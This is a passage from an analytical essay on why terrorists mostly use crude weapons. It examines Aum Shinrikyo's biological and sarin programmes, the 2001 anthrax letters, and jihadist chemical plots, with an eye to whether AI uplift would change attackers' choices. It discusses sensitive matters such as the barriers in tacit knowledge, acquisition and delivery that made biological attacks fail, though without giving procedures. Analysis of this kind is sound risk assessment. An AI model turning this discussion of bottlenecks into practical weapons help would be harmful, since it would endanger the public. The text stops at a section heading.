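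Clarke and Newman offer a different kind of evidence, a weapon that many groups could get but few used. Factories had produced an estimated 700,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles since the 1970s, and many were thought to be held by groups hostile to the United States. Yet as of 2008 nobody seemed to have fired one at an American airliner. Clarke and Newman infer that terrorists will keep favouring guns and explosives except in unusual circumstances. The evidence is not clear-cut, though, because these missiles take training to use. Al Qaeda did fire two at an Israeli airliner in Kenya in 2002, and both missed.

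Attackers can also prefer crude means for reasons unrelated to damage. Ann Hansen, a member of the Canadian anarchist group Direct Action, recalled that the group kept some actions "small and simple" so that others could join without risking long prison sentences, according to a longer guide from CREST.

Some people, such as the poison enthusiasts Hughes and Leahy, have the opposite preference. In the formula, an exotic weapon has a high $V$ for them even if it would harm fewer people than a gun. They may already be trying, so help would mainly raise their chance of success. The preference explanation can still hold for everyone else, but attackers don't all share one preference.

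If most attackers prefer crude means, making a harder method easier should change little. Olvera adds that AI also helps with bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so it doesn't yet do much to change which method looks best. But even if AI helped with every method, it could narrow the gap between crude methods and harder ones. Crude methods have little room to improve, because a shooting already works most of the time and costs little. A method that is expensive and usually fails has much more to gain from the same general help with planning and research.

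The reason attackers prefer the crude method also matters. Those who prefer a gun because they can choose whom to shoot have no use for a virus, however easy it becomes to make. Others may prefer a gun only because it is good enough and takes little work, and they might switch if the alternative were just as easy. It is hard to tell from past attacks which group an attacker belongs to.

### Fear of failure, delay and arrest

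Someone who wants a weapon that is harder to make, and could probably make it, may still choose a simpler one. Suppose one method nearly always works, while another would do a hundred times the harm but succeeds one time in fifty. On average, the second method does about twice as much harm. But an attacker who expects only one try, and dreads going to prison without having achieved anything, may well choose the first.

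The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman has long described terrorist groups as radical in their politics but conservative in their operations. Clarke and Newman likewise expect terrorists to avoid unfamiliar weapons unless they have no other way to carry out their mission. Money may be part of the reason. Shapiro describes work by Feinstein and Kaplan in which groups with little capital have good reason to start with small attacks they can pay for from current income. As their resources grow, they can better afford the risk that a large attack fails.

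Groups also have leaders who can reject a plan, as Bin Ladin did when he cancelled the East Asian half of the aircraft plot. A lone actor has no superior to veto an overambitious plan, but also has no colleagues to replace what is lost if the plan fails, so it isn't obvious whether groups or lone actors should be more cautious.

Delay alone can put an attacker off. Allodi (2018), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, illustrates this with an attack on an industrial computer system. A simple first stage is certain to work and secures a fraction $\alpha$ of the total value $V$. The attacker can stop there or go on to a second stage, which costs a further $C_2$, takes time $t$ and works with probability $p$. With a discount rate $\delta$ for the attacker's impatience, going on is worthwhile only if

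$$p(1-\alpha)V e^{-\delta t} > C_2$$

Allodi's illustrative values are $V = 1000$, $p = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.8$ and $C_2 = 200$. If the first stage secures half the value, the second is worth attempting only if it takes less than about 0.87 units of time, or ten months if the discount rate is annual. If the first stage secures three-quarters of the value, the second is never worth attempting. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small improvement could change a decision. An attacker who secures half the value at once would stop there if the second stage took a year, but would continue if it took six months.

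Allodi also points out that some attackers may prefer a likely success with small consequences to an unlikely catastrophe. Even a large improvement in an unreliable method may not persuade them to use it. If its chance of success rises tenfold, from 2 to 20 per cent, it still fails four times out of five.

Terrorists' own accounts only partly support the reliability explanation. The IRA did call off some operations for fear of detection, and Gerry Bradley recalled that it regularly did so when an army helicopter was overhead. But Stone accepted worse odds than usual for a bigger prize. A second IRA member said that as policing improved, operations became less frequent but tended to be larger set pieces. That makes sense if every operation carries some fixed risk of arrest, because a group can then reduce its total risk by attacking less often and attempting more each time.

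On the reliability explanation, attackers' choices depend on whether they trust the harder method. Similarly, according to CREST's summary, security measures affect terrorists more through how effective they seem than through their mere presence. An AI system that gave novices false confidence could therefore increase attempts without increasing successes. A system that improved their odds might have little effect at first if they had no way to check its advice. If attackers believed that an AI company was watching for dangerous requests, using its system would add to the risk of detection they were trying to avoid.

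### The work-averse cyber attacker

Terrorist attacks by sophisticated means are too few for a good statistical test of these ideas, but cybercrime offers far more data. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular software vulnerability. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) point out that attackers on the web were making real use of about a hundred of the roughly 50,000 known vulnerabilities. Yet many security standards are based on the assumption that attackers will sooner or later exploit any serious vulnerability.

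They explain this by assuming that effort is costly. A criminal who attacks computers in bulk already has an exploit that works. Its returns fall as people patch their machines, but building a new exploit has a large upfront cost, so the criminal waits. For an attacker who looks only one update ahead, the best time to wait is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,M\right)$$

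- $C$ is the cost of building the new exploit.
- $r$ is the revenue from each compromised machine.
- $\lambda$ is the rate at which people patch their machines.
- $\delta$ is the attacker's discount rate.
- $M$ is the number of extra machines that the new exploit would reach.

The attacker waits longer to adopt a new exploit as the cost rises, and less time as the revenue or the number of new machines rises. As the cost approaches zero, the attacker no longer has an economic reason to wait and might adopt a new exploit at any time, even one that adds little. The security standards assume this kind of all-powerful attacker.

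To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records that the security firm Symantec had collected from more than a million computers, with up to three years of attacks on each. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines, which gave them about 2.3 million observations. The second attack in a pair became more likely to target a new vulnerability than the old one only when the two were around 800 days apart. Even at 1,000 days apart, about a fifth used the same exploit. Attackers also rarely deployed a second exploit against a program version they could already attack.

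Internet Explorer was an exception, because attackers had used two exploits against the same version. The researchers examined the code and found that the second exploit was little more than a rearrangement of the first and had taken almost no effort to make. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether attackers will use another method once it takes little effort, and here they did. But it is only one pair of exploits, and the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the anomaly.

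The slow turnover alone doesn't show that attackers avoid work. A constraint could also explain it, if only a handful of people can write good exploits. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they can't rule it out. Their model also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks reached. The data are from 2013 or earlier, when criminals had no AI to write exploits for them.

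Cybercriminals can attack thousands of machines, lose little when one attack fails and learn from the result, whereas most mass killers who attack a crowd get one chance. The finding that transfers better to mass killers is that attackers who are content with an old method can look exactly like attackers who have no interest in a new one. If nobody adopts a difficult method for a long time, that is therefore poor evidence that nobody would adopt it if it became easy.

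### Copying what others have done

The explanations so far involve attackers comparing methods, even if badly, but many attackers may never do so. A person who has watched coverage of ten vehicle attacks knows that such an attack is possible and roughly what it involves, and may copy it. The wave of anthrax hoaxes in 1998 and the spread of explosive drones from Ukraine to Colombia both look like copying. In Cronin's history of dynamite, successful bombings similarly drew more people to anarchism and led to further bombings. Russian revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with dynamite only in 1881, fourteen years after its invention, which suggests that availability alone may not bring a method into use quickly.

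CREST's longer guide describes an attack by the Weather Underground, an American left-wing group, on a warehouse that one member often passed. The group planned the attack and carried it out on the same day. Evidence from an online hacking game is mixed. In *What Victims Take Away* (2026), active attackers often reused attacks that had succeeded against them, but of the 77 players who had been attacked before making their first attack, only six began by copying one they had received.

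The attention explanation is difficult to separate from the others because imitation can produce choices that look rational. Methods that work get more coverage and leave behind more people who know how to use them, so they spread. After enough rounds of copying, most attackers will use cheap and reliable methods even if none of them ever compared costs. A researcher who then scores those methods against MURDEROUS will find a good fit and may wrongly conclude that the attackers chose carefully. Even the 800 days in the cybercrime data might partly reflect imitation, since mass attackers mostly take their exploits from a shared pool, and the commercial kits they bought typically contained only three or four.

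Timing can help distinguish attackers who copy others from those who compare methods for themselves. Attackers who compare methods should switch soon after a harder one becomes easier, whether or not anyone else has used it. Imitators should switch in a cluster after they see an example. If attackers copy one another, an AI model that made a difficult weapon easier might have no visible effect for years, until one attacker succeeded and others noticed. A chatbot could also do harm just by mentioning a method the user hadn't considered, even if it gave no technical help.

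Imitation alone can't explain why attackers choose simpler methods, however. Most adults have heard of anthrax and nerve gas, so attackers almost certainly know that such weapons exist. Some plotters also looked into a harder method before dropping it.

### Where the predictions differ

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. Someone might be unable to make a virus, have no wish to use one and never have thought about it. Giving that person the ability would change nothing, because the other two reasons would still be enough. This makes it risky to generalise from people who tried a difficult weapon and failed. Inability clearly held them back, but they had chosen to try, and the much larger number who never did may have had other reasons as well.

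| Explanation | Why attackers use crude means | If a harder method becomes easier | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | They cannot manage harder methods | More successes among people already trying, and more attempts by others, until another difficult step stops them | Attackers who could use the harder method, and whose aims it would serve, still choose a crude one |
| Preference | Crude means serve their aims better | Little change, except among people whose aims need the harder method or who chose the crude one only to save effort | Attackers with modest aims switch in large numbers even though the crude method is still just as easy |
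| Reliability | They fear failure, delay and detection | Little change until attackers trust the method, then a possibly sudden rise | Attackers often accept long odds when a safer method would achieve their aim |
| Attention | They copy what they have seen | Little change until a publicised success or a suggestion brings the method to mind, then a cluster of imitations | Attackers switch promptly with no example to copy |

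## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

Two cases let us test these predictions more closely than attack statistics do. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about five years trying to make biological and chemical weapons, and in 1995 it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Both attacks used sophisticated means, and we know enough about each to follow some of the attackers' decisions, including many of Aum's that led nowhere.

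Most of what we know about Aum's decisions comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned these people in detail about the biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed people. The interviews took place well over a decade after the events, and Danzig's team warned that their account still had gaps.

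### How Aum turned to violence

Aum grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio founded in the mid-1980s by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that it had another 30,000 followers in Russia and elsewhere at its peak, and that Asahara chose doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities as his closest aides. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel, says followers' donations gave Aum access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Bleek says only that it was willing to spend millions on unconventional weapons.

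The violence began with a cover-up. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara, who feared attention from the authorities, had the body burned in secret. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who had become disillusioned and tried to leave. A few months later they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out these and later crimes. Bleek thinks each crime lowered their inhibitions about the next and, by implicating them, made it harder for them to leave.

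Asahara had predicted an apocalypse since 1985. At first he taught that he and his followers could avert it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. He seems to have made the last change after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

This history gives evidence of Aum's aim that doesn't depend on its choice of weapon. A group that wants to start the apocalypse has an obvious reason to seek weapons more destructive than guns and knives.

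### The biological programme

Asahara doesn't seem to have compared weapons very carefully. While planning the lawyer's murder, he asked his disciples what the most potent poison was, and one answered botulinum toxin. The killers used other means, but after the election Asahara ordered his followers to acquire the toxin.

In 1990 the sect released large amounts of its material near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. The sect's own tests had suggested that the material was harmless, and nobody fell ill. One member fell into a vat of it, nearly drowned and showed no symptoms of poisoning, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published the Danzig study.

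That autumn the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

They started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. Bleek found no outside event that explained the timing and attributes it to Asahara's whims. In 1993 the sect released its material in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Further releases in Tokyo also seem to have harmed nobody. Aum then returned to botulinum toxin, used it against several individuals and a subway station, and failed again.

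Bleek's best guess is that Aum never had a dangerous form of either organism, but he also calls the failure overdetermined. Even if the sect had obtained one, it would probably have struggled to grow it, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and its crude methods would have spread the agent badly. Solving one of these problems would have achieved little unless Aum also solved the others.

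Aum caused some of its own difficulties. The leaders did most of the key work themselves, which kept it secret but shut out people with useful skills. According to CNAS, they also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Members kept getting distracted as well. They studied giant mirrors in space, visited an archive in Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. Bleek thinks this bungling explains Aum's failure about as well as the difficulty of biological weapons does, so a better-run group might have got further.

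Asahara decided that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it.

### The switch to sarin

Aum worked on both biological and chemical weapons, but eventually came to focus mainly on chemical ones. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in a residential part of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 five members released it during the morning rush hour on three Tokyo subway lines that meet at Kasumigaseki, the government district. The police raided Aum's headquarters two days later. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

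Sources differ on the death toll. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, lists eight deaths in Matsumoto and 13 in Tokyo, for a total of 21. CNAS gave a total of 20 in 2011. ABC News reports that a 14th victim of the subway attack died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, which would bring the total to 22. The number of injured in Tokyo depends on who is counted. The agency's figure of more than 5,800 covers people who received benefit payments under a law for Aum's victims, while a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) gives 6,252.

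People draw opposite lessons from these numbers. Bergen stresses that a sect with scientists and a fortune killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed place, and concludes that Aum never built a true weapon of mass destruction. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation argues in *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (Security Debrief, 2011) that such attacks are hard but far from impossible. He says Aum had several chances to do far more damage and missed them only because of luck and its own strange internal dynamics.

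Bucci seems closer to the truth about the chemical weapons. Danzig's team concluded that Aum's chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested, and the toll of a single attack is a poor guide to what the attackers could have done. Bucci is less convincing on the biological weapons, because Aum would have needed to get lucky several times.

### Tacit knowledge

Danzig explains the chemists' success and the biologists' failure largely in terms of tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that written instructions leave out. A recipe may tell a novice baker to knead the dough until it feels right, but the novice doesn't know what "right" feels like. If the loaf comes out flat, the novice may not know which mistake caused it. People usually acquire this knowledge by repetition, ideally beside someone who already has it.

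At the launch of the study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemical work, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". His claim about chemical work was limited to people with appropriate training.

Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology. But Aum was trying to grow bacteria, and he had little practical experience with them. An analyst who judged Aum's ability by its members' degrees would have overestimated it. Threat models that sort people by their qualifications, such as Righetti's, could overestimate ability in the same way, although Righetti tries to allow for this by assuming that only some people in each group could do the laboratory work.

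Tacit knowledge also helps explain why secrecy was such a handicap. A secretive group can read published papers without telling anyone what it is doing, but it can't easily bring in an experienced colleague to watch its work and point out mistakes, since the colleague might go to the police. Danzig's team expected other groups to face the same trade-off.

The contrast between biology and chemistry may be less general than it looks, though. Aum's chemists could also get what they needed more easily. And with only one group to study, we can't separate the difficulty of the two fields from the abilities of the few people who worked in each. If Aum had recruited an experienced bacteriologist and a mediocre chemist, the results might have been reversed. Chemical work wasn't easy for Aum either, as it had accidents in both programmes and trouble delivering both kinds of agent.

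How much of this knowledge an AI model could supply is one of the main disputes about uplift.

### How the explanations fare against Aum

Aum fits the constraint explanation in one respect, since it wanted biological weapons, spent years on them and could not make them work. But when they failed, it put its effort into nerve agents, another sophisticated means, even though it had bought AK-47 rifles and equipment to make its own copies. A constraint can therefore rule out one difficult method without leading the attacker to an easy one.

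The case also counts against the idea that attackers simply minimise effort. Aum's biological attacks failed in 1990 and again in 1993, and the group continued the work despite repeated accidents. "It's striking that they kept coming back to this," Danzig said.

Aum's apocalyptic aim can explain this persistence in its attacks on crowds, but its attacks on individuals are harder to explain. Members had already strangled a former follower with a rope, so they knew a simple way to kill one person. Yet they later tried to kill individuals with botulinum toxin and various chemical agents, and Bleek says that these attempts failed. This choice of weapons contradicts the claim that attackers use the simplest method that serves their aim. One could defend the claim by saying that these attacks were rehearsals, or that Aum valued exotic weapons for their own sake. The second explanation isn't far-fetched,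 given Aum's interest in earthquake machines. But inferring the aim from the weapon would make the claim untestable.

The reliability explanation combines a fear of failure with a fear of detection. Aum's leaders tolerated failure very well, but they feared detection enough to dismantle their facilities after a few arrests for land fraud. Danzig's team called the police pursuit "remarkably lax" but found that even occasional police action, or the expectation of it, badly disrupted the weapons work.

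Asahara picked his first biological weapon because someone mentioned it, which fits the attention explanation. However, the weapon that came to mind was the most potent poison, not the most common way of killing people. Attackers who choose whatever catches their attention will usually choose crude means because most publicised attacks use them, but someone who pays more attention to science fiction and weapons research may choose a much harder method.

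### The letters

The plan behind the anthrax letters was far simpler. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the sender posted at least five envelopes in two batches in September and October 2001, to media organisations in New York and Florida and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died: two men who worked at a Washington postal centre, a photo editor at the Florida company, a New York hospital worker and a 94-year-old Connecticut woman.

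The sender avoided the delivery problem that Aum never solved for its biological agents by using the post, but could expect to reach relatively few people that way. The sender also had little control over who would fall ill, and nobody named on the recovered envelopes died. The disruption was much larger than the death toll. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one postal centre stayed closed for more than three years.

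The notes in the letters suggest that the sender's main aim was not to kill as many people as possible. In the first batch, the sender told readers to take penicillin, and in the second, that the powder was anthrax. Both warnings made treatment more likely. A sender who mainly wanted deaths would presumably have given no warning, but one who wanted to cause fear or draw attention to anthrax had good reason to announce it.

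### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI first spent a long time investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist whom the government eventually paid $5.8 million. By 2007, genetic tests had led investigators to a flask of anthrax that Bruce Ivins had created and maintained at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Investigators say they ruled out everyone else with access to it. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he hadn't usually done, and he couldn't explain why. Prosecutors were preparing to charge him when he killed himself in July 2008. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

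No court has tested that conclusion, and the scientific evidence is weaker than the department first claimed. A National Academies committee reported that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee found the genetic similarities consistent with the FBI's account, but said that investigators had not fully explored other explanations. It took no position on Ivins's guilt. *Anthrax* (2014), by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the FBI had no common framework for its contractors' genetic tests and gave no measures of uncertainty when it interpreted the results.

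The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone. Paul Keim, a geneticist whose laboratory tested samples for the bureau, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Science in anthrax letter case comes under attack* that the committee had affirmed the strength of the match to Ivins's flask. ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* reported that Claire Fraser-Liggett, another geneticist on the case, said she would have voted to acquit Ivins. It also found that Ivins had given the FBI several samples that matched the letters, which would be odd if he was trying to hide the source.

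Government lawyers contradicted each other. In 2011, those defending the Army against a lawsuit by a victim's family told a court that Ivins's laboratory lacked equipment he would have needed. They withdrew the statement within days, according to ProPublica's *Justice Department Retracts Court Filings That Undercut FBI's Anthrax Case*.

Ivins probably sent the letters. The case against him rests on many pieces of circumstantial evidence, and no later review produced a better suspect. The public evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, so any lesson that depends on his being the sender is just as uncertain.

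### How rare was the skill?

The department described Ivins as one of very few anthrax researchers in the country who could have prepared such pure spores. Some of his colleagues disagreed, saying he had never done part of the work and could not have done it unnoticed in that laboratory. The committee endorsed neither view. It could reach no significant conclusions about the sender's skills because nobody knew which methods the sender had used (Associated Press, 2011).

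It may therefore be wrong to say that hardly anyone could have prepared the spores. The letters still count as a sophisticated means, because scarce material is enough to meet the definition and only certain laboratories kept this strain. But they are better evidence that access matters than that rare skill does.

The disagreement also shows how hard tacit knowledge is to measure from outside. Colleagues who had worked beside Ivins for years and investigators who spent 600,000 hours on the case couldn't agree on what he was able to do. It isn't surprising, then, that expert estimates of how many Americans could misuse a viral genome differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

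### A disputed motive

If Ivins did send the letters, his motive is disputed. The department believed that he feared for the anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for more than 20 years, and that the attacks rescued it. But his former boss, Gerard Andrews, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had already approved a full year of funding for a new vaccine that summer and planned to spend well over $15 million on it. Ivins also shared patent rights in the vaccine, but his lawyer says that prosecutors privately dismissed money as a motive. A panel of experts who reviewed his psychiatric records under a court order concluded that he wanted revenge and validation, both personal and professional, according to The Washington Times (2011).

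These motives have different implications for the four explanations. If he wanted to make people value an anthrax vaccine, only anthrax would do, and mailing it was about the easiest way to deliver it, so he would have used the simplest method that served his aim. If he wanted revenge, he had many simpler options, including the handguns the FBI later found in his home. The choice of anthrax is itself part of the case for the vaccine motive, so it would be circular to use that motive to explain the choice.

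Ivins's later behaviour allows a rare comparison of weapon choice within one person. In July 2008, with the FBI closing in, he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him. Agents who searched his home found hundreds of rounds of ammunition and body armour. According to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011), the psychiatric panel concluded that only his involuntary commitment to hospital had prevented a mass shooting. A man with more than two decades of experience with anthrax apparently turned to guns when he wanted to kill particular people. This fits the preference explanation well but isn't conclusive, because he was under close surveillance by then and may have had no realistic chance of using anything else.

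### Insiders

Both Aum and the sender of the letters used what was most accessible to them. Aum's successful weapon came from the field its members knew better, and Ivins, if he was the sender, used the organism he worked with every day. A method that is sophisticated for almost everyone can be fairly easy for an insider, whose job provides both the material and the skill. The constraint explanation barely applies to such people. They are rarely a danger because there are few of them and hardly any want to kill.

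Ivins's employer missed many warning signs that look obvious in hindsight. According to Reynolds, the panel found that his decades-long history of mental problems should have barred him from a security clearance and from work with dangerous pathogens. He had also stalked a fellow researcher and burgled sorority houses. The panel didn't claim that such signs would identify the next attacker. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that none of the panel's members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists.

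Screening people with access to dangerous organisms can't single out the dangerous person, because attackers are so rare. Suppose 10,000 people have access and one of them would attack. A test that catches nine in ten attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in twenty would flag about 500 innocent people, and might miss the attacker. Screening can still be worthwhile, especially if it looks for serious misconduct instead of mental illness in general.

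### What people copied

The letters also test the attention explanation, because few methods of attack have had so much publicity. In *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (Mauroni, 2026), a former Pentagon analyst recalls that reports of suspicious white powder became rampant afterwards, but says that there hasn't been another anthrax attack since 2001. People still mail suspicious substances. In October 2026, on the 25th anniversary, the FBI was investigating letters containing them sent to senators and other officials, according to Roll Call's *‘Suspicious substances’ target senators on anniversary of attack* (2026).

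Imitators have mostly copied the part that anyone can copy, an envelope with something alarming in it. This suggests that publicity can spread an idea quickly but doesn't supply the means to carry it out, as one would expect if attention and constraint both matter. Some hoaxers probably wanted only to frighten people and would not have used anthrax even if they'd had it. Governments also tightened controls after 2001, so the original difficulty doesn't fully explain the lack of real attacks.

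### What each attacker had

| | Aum's biological weapons | Aum's sarin | The letters, if Ivins sent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Millions of dollars, shared with its other weapons | The same budget | Very little of his own, but the use of an Army laboratory |
| Training | A virologist working outside his field | People trained for the work | More than 20 years of anthrax research |
| Access | Probably never had a dangerous organism | Materials easier to get than for biological work | Kept the organism at work |
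| Persistence | Attacks in 1990 and 1993, all failures | Mass attacks in 1994 and 1995 | Two mailings three weeks apart |
| Deaths | None | 21 or 22 | 5 |

Money seems to have been a poor substitute for training and access. Aum used its money to make very large amounts of biological material that had no effect, while the sender of the anthrax letters needed very little material.

Persistence is harder to judge. Danzig's team warned that a group's early failures may be a sign that it will succeed if it keeps going, and Aum's record from 1990 to 1995 supports that. But Aum didn't get better at biological weapons. Its last biological attacks failed as the first ones had, and it succeeded only with chemical weapons. Persistence helped mainly by giving the group time to switch.

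### How far two cases go

Bleek counts Aum's programme and the letters as the only two known attempts by non-state attackers to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One of the two killed people. If we treated them as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1 to 99 per cent, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how often such attempts work. They also aren't a random sample, because both became famous and we don't know how many people gave up before anyone noticed them.

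The cases are much more useful for refuting sweeping claims. Aum made a nerve agent, which disproves the claim that only states can, and it failed to produce a working biological weapon despite having money and scientists. Both cases show that some attackers choose sophisticated means, and their reasons may be as different as hastening the apocalypse and, possibly, saving a vaccine programme.

People have drawn overly strong conclusions from these two attacks before. Leitenberg recalls that after them, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, but no such event has happened.

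Danzig's team compared the danger from extremist groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded (CNAS, 2011). The comparison is apt, but it doesn't include an estimate of what fraction of groups are dangerous. Aum's history is consistent with one violent group in a hundred being able to do what Aum did, or one in a thousand. The chance of at least one such group among the next fifty would be about 40 per cent at the first rate and about 5 per cent at the second.

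## Chemical and ricin plots that failed or were abandoned

Most known chemical and biological plots ended before the weapons killed anyone. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks and the anthrax letters were exceptions. If attackers use a weapon and it works badly, we learn something about the weapon. If police or soldiers interrupt the work, we usually can't tell whether it would have succeeded. If a leader calls off the plan, we may learn from the reason what the attackers wanted. The main jihadist cases since the late 1990s include all three endings, and some combine two.

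### Al Qaeda before 2001

Al Qaeda seems to have become interested in chemical and biological weapons partly because Americans kept worrying about them in public. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought a computer in Kabul that al Qaeda's leaders had used. It held a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, saying that al Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Of the cases here, this one most directly supports the idea that public attention to a weapon can interest attackers in it.

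According to files on the same computer, the programme's starting budget was a few thousand dollars, about one per cent of what the 11 September attacks cost. Members tested poisons on animals at a camp in Afghanistan. The 9/11 Commission reported that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree, spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar.

The American invasion ended this work, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001. A presidential commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the biological programme had been further along than American agencies had believed before the war. But there is no public evidence that Sufaat ever had a dangerous strain. He had worked for about two years, and it is hard to say what he would have achieved with more time, although Aum had failed despite working for longer with far more money.

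An analyst who relied on al Qaeda's own statements would have badly overestimated its chemical and nuclear capability, though not necessarily its interest in such weapons. Bin Ladin told a visiting Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had material for a nuclear weapon, but this was almost certainly false, and he had probably bought radioactive waste. In November 2001 he told a journalist that al Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

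### The New York subway plot

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that an al Qaeda cell had planned to release poison gas in the New York subway in early 2003. According to Suskind, Zawahiri cancelled the attack about 45 days before it was due. The story came from a CIA informant. When the book appeared, former American officials confirmed that they had received the warning but disagreed about how real the plot had been.

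If the story is true, this is the clearest case of a leader's decision to stop, but the reason is uncertain. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in his memoir that Zawahiri had called it off for something better. Perhaps Zawahiri thought that a gas attack with a modest death toll would look like a step down after 11 September. That would be a preference for a more ambitious attack, not a simpler one. He may also have doubted that the device would work, as the reliability explanation would predict, and "something better" would have been a more flattering reason to give his followers.

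Moral objections probably don't explain the decision. In May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, issued a religious ruling that permitted using such weapons against large numbers of American civilians, so people who wanted religious approval could find it.

### Chlorine and mustard in Iraq and Syria

From late 2006 to mid-2007, al Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to a series of bombs, hoping the gas would kill people. After three attacks in Anbar province on one day in March 2007, American forces reported two deaths and about 350 people ill from the gas. But Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the bombers, later said that the blasts were causing the deaths and that "nobody is dying from chlorine".

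The chlorine bombs were a technical failure if the aim was to kill more people than ordinary bombs would. It isn't clear that this failure ended the campaign. American forces worked hard to secure Iraq's chlorine and killed or captured many of the bomb makers. The group may have stopped because the weapon was disappointing or because it had run out of people to make it.

Al Qaeda in Iraq's later return to chlorine suggests that it had not concluded the gas was useless. After growing into Islamic State, the group used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi soldiers and Kurdish forces in Syria. Its commanders may have valued the fear and confusion that gas causes on a battlefield, even when few people die.

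Islamic State had advantages that no earlier terrorist group had. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters, had attracted some 40,000 foreign recruits, and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Between 2015 and 2017 it made sulphur mustard, a blister agent that armies used in the First World War, but its product was weak by the standards of that war. Leitenberg cites a tally of 76 alleged chemical attacks that lists no deaths. The true death toll may be slightly higher, because in March 2016 Iraqi officials told the Associated Press that a chemical attack on the town of Taza had injured about 600 people and that a three-year-old girl had died after it.

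The constraint explanation fits the weak mustard fairly well. If a group with territory, money and tens of thousands of recruits couldn't make a good version of a century-old weapon, a lone beginner would presumably struggle more. The comparison is imperfect because Islamic State was working under air attack. American forces captured a leading figure in the programme in early 2016, and Iraqi forces retook Mosul, its main base, in July 2017. Military force ended the programme, as it had ended al Qaeda's laboratory, so we don't know how much better the mustard would have become.

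Islamic State's attacks abroad are better evidence of what attackers choose. In November 2015, when it was already making mustard gas, the group sent men to attack Paris with rifles and explosive belts, and they killed 130 people. Its choice was constrained, because moving a chemical weapon from Iraq to France would have been difficult and risky. But rifles were also easier to get in Europe and more likely to work, and the Paris attacks killed more people than any chemical attack the group carried out.

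Islamic State once guided a chemical plot from a distance. In 2017 two brothers in Sydney, in contact with a controller from the group, tried to get a bomb onto an airliner. When that failed, they began work on a device to release poison gas. Australian police arrested them and said the device was far from working. In the two weeks between the failed bombing and their arrest, the brothers didn't fall back on knives or a car.

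### Three ricin plots

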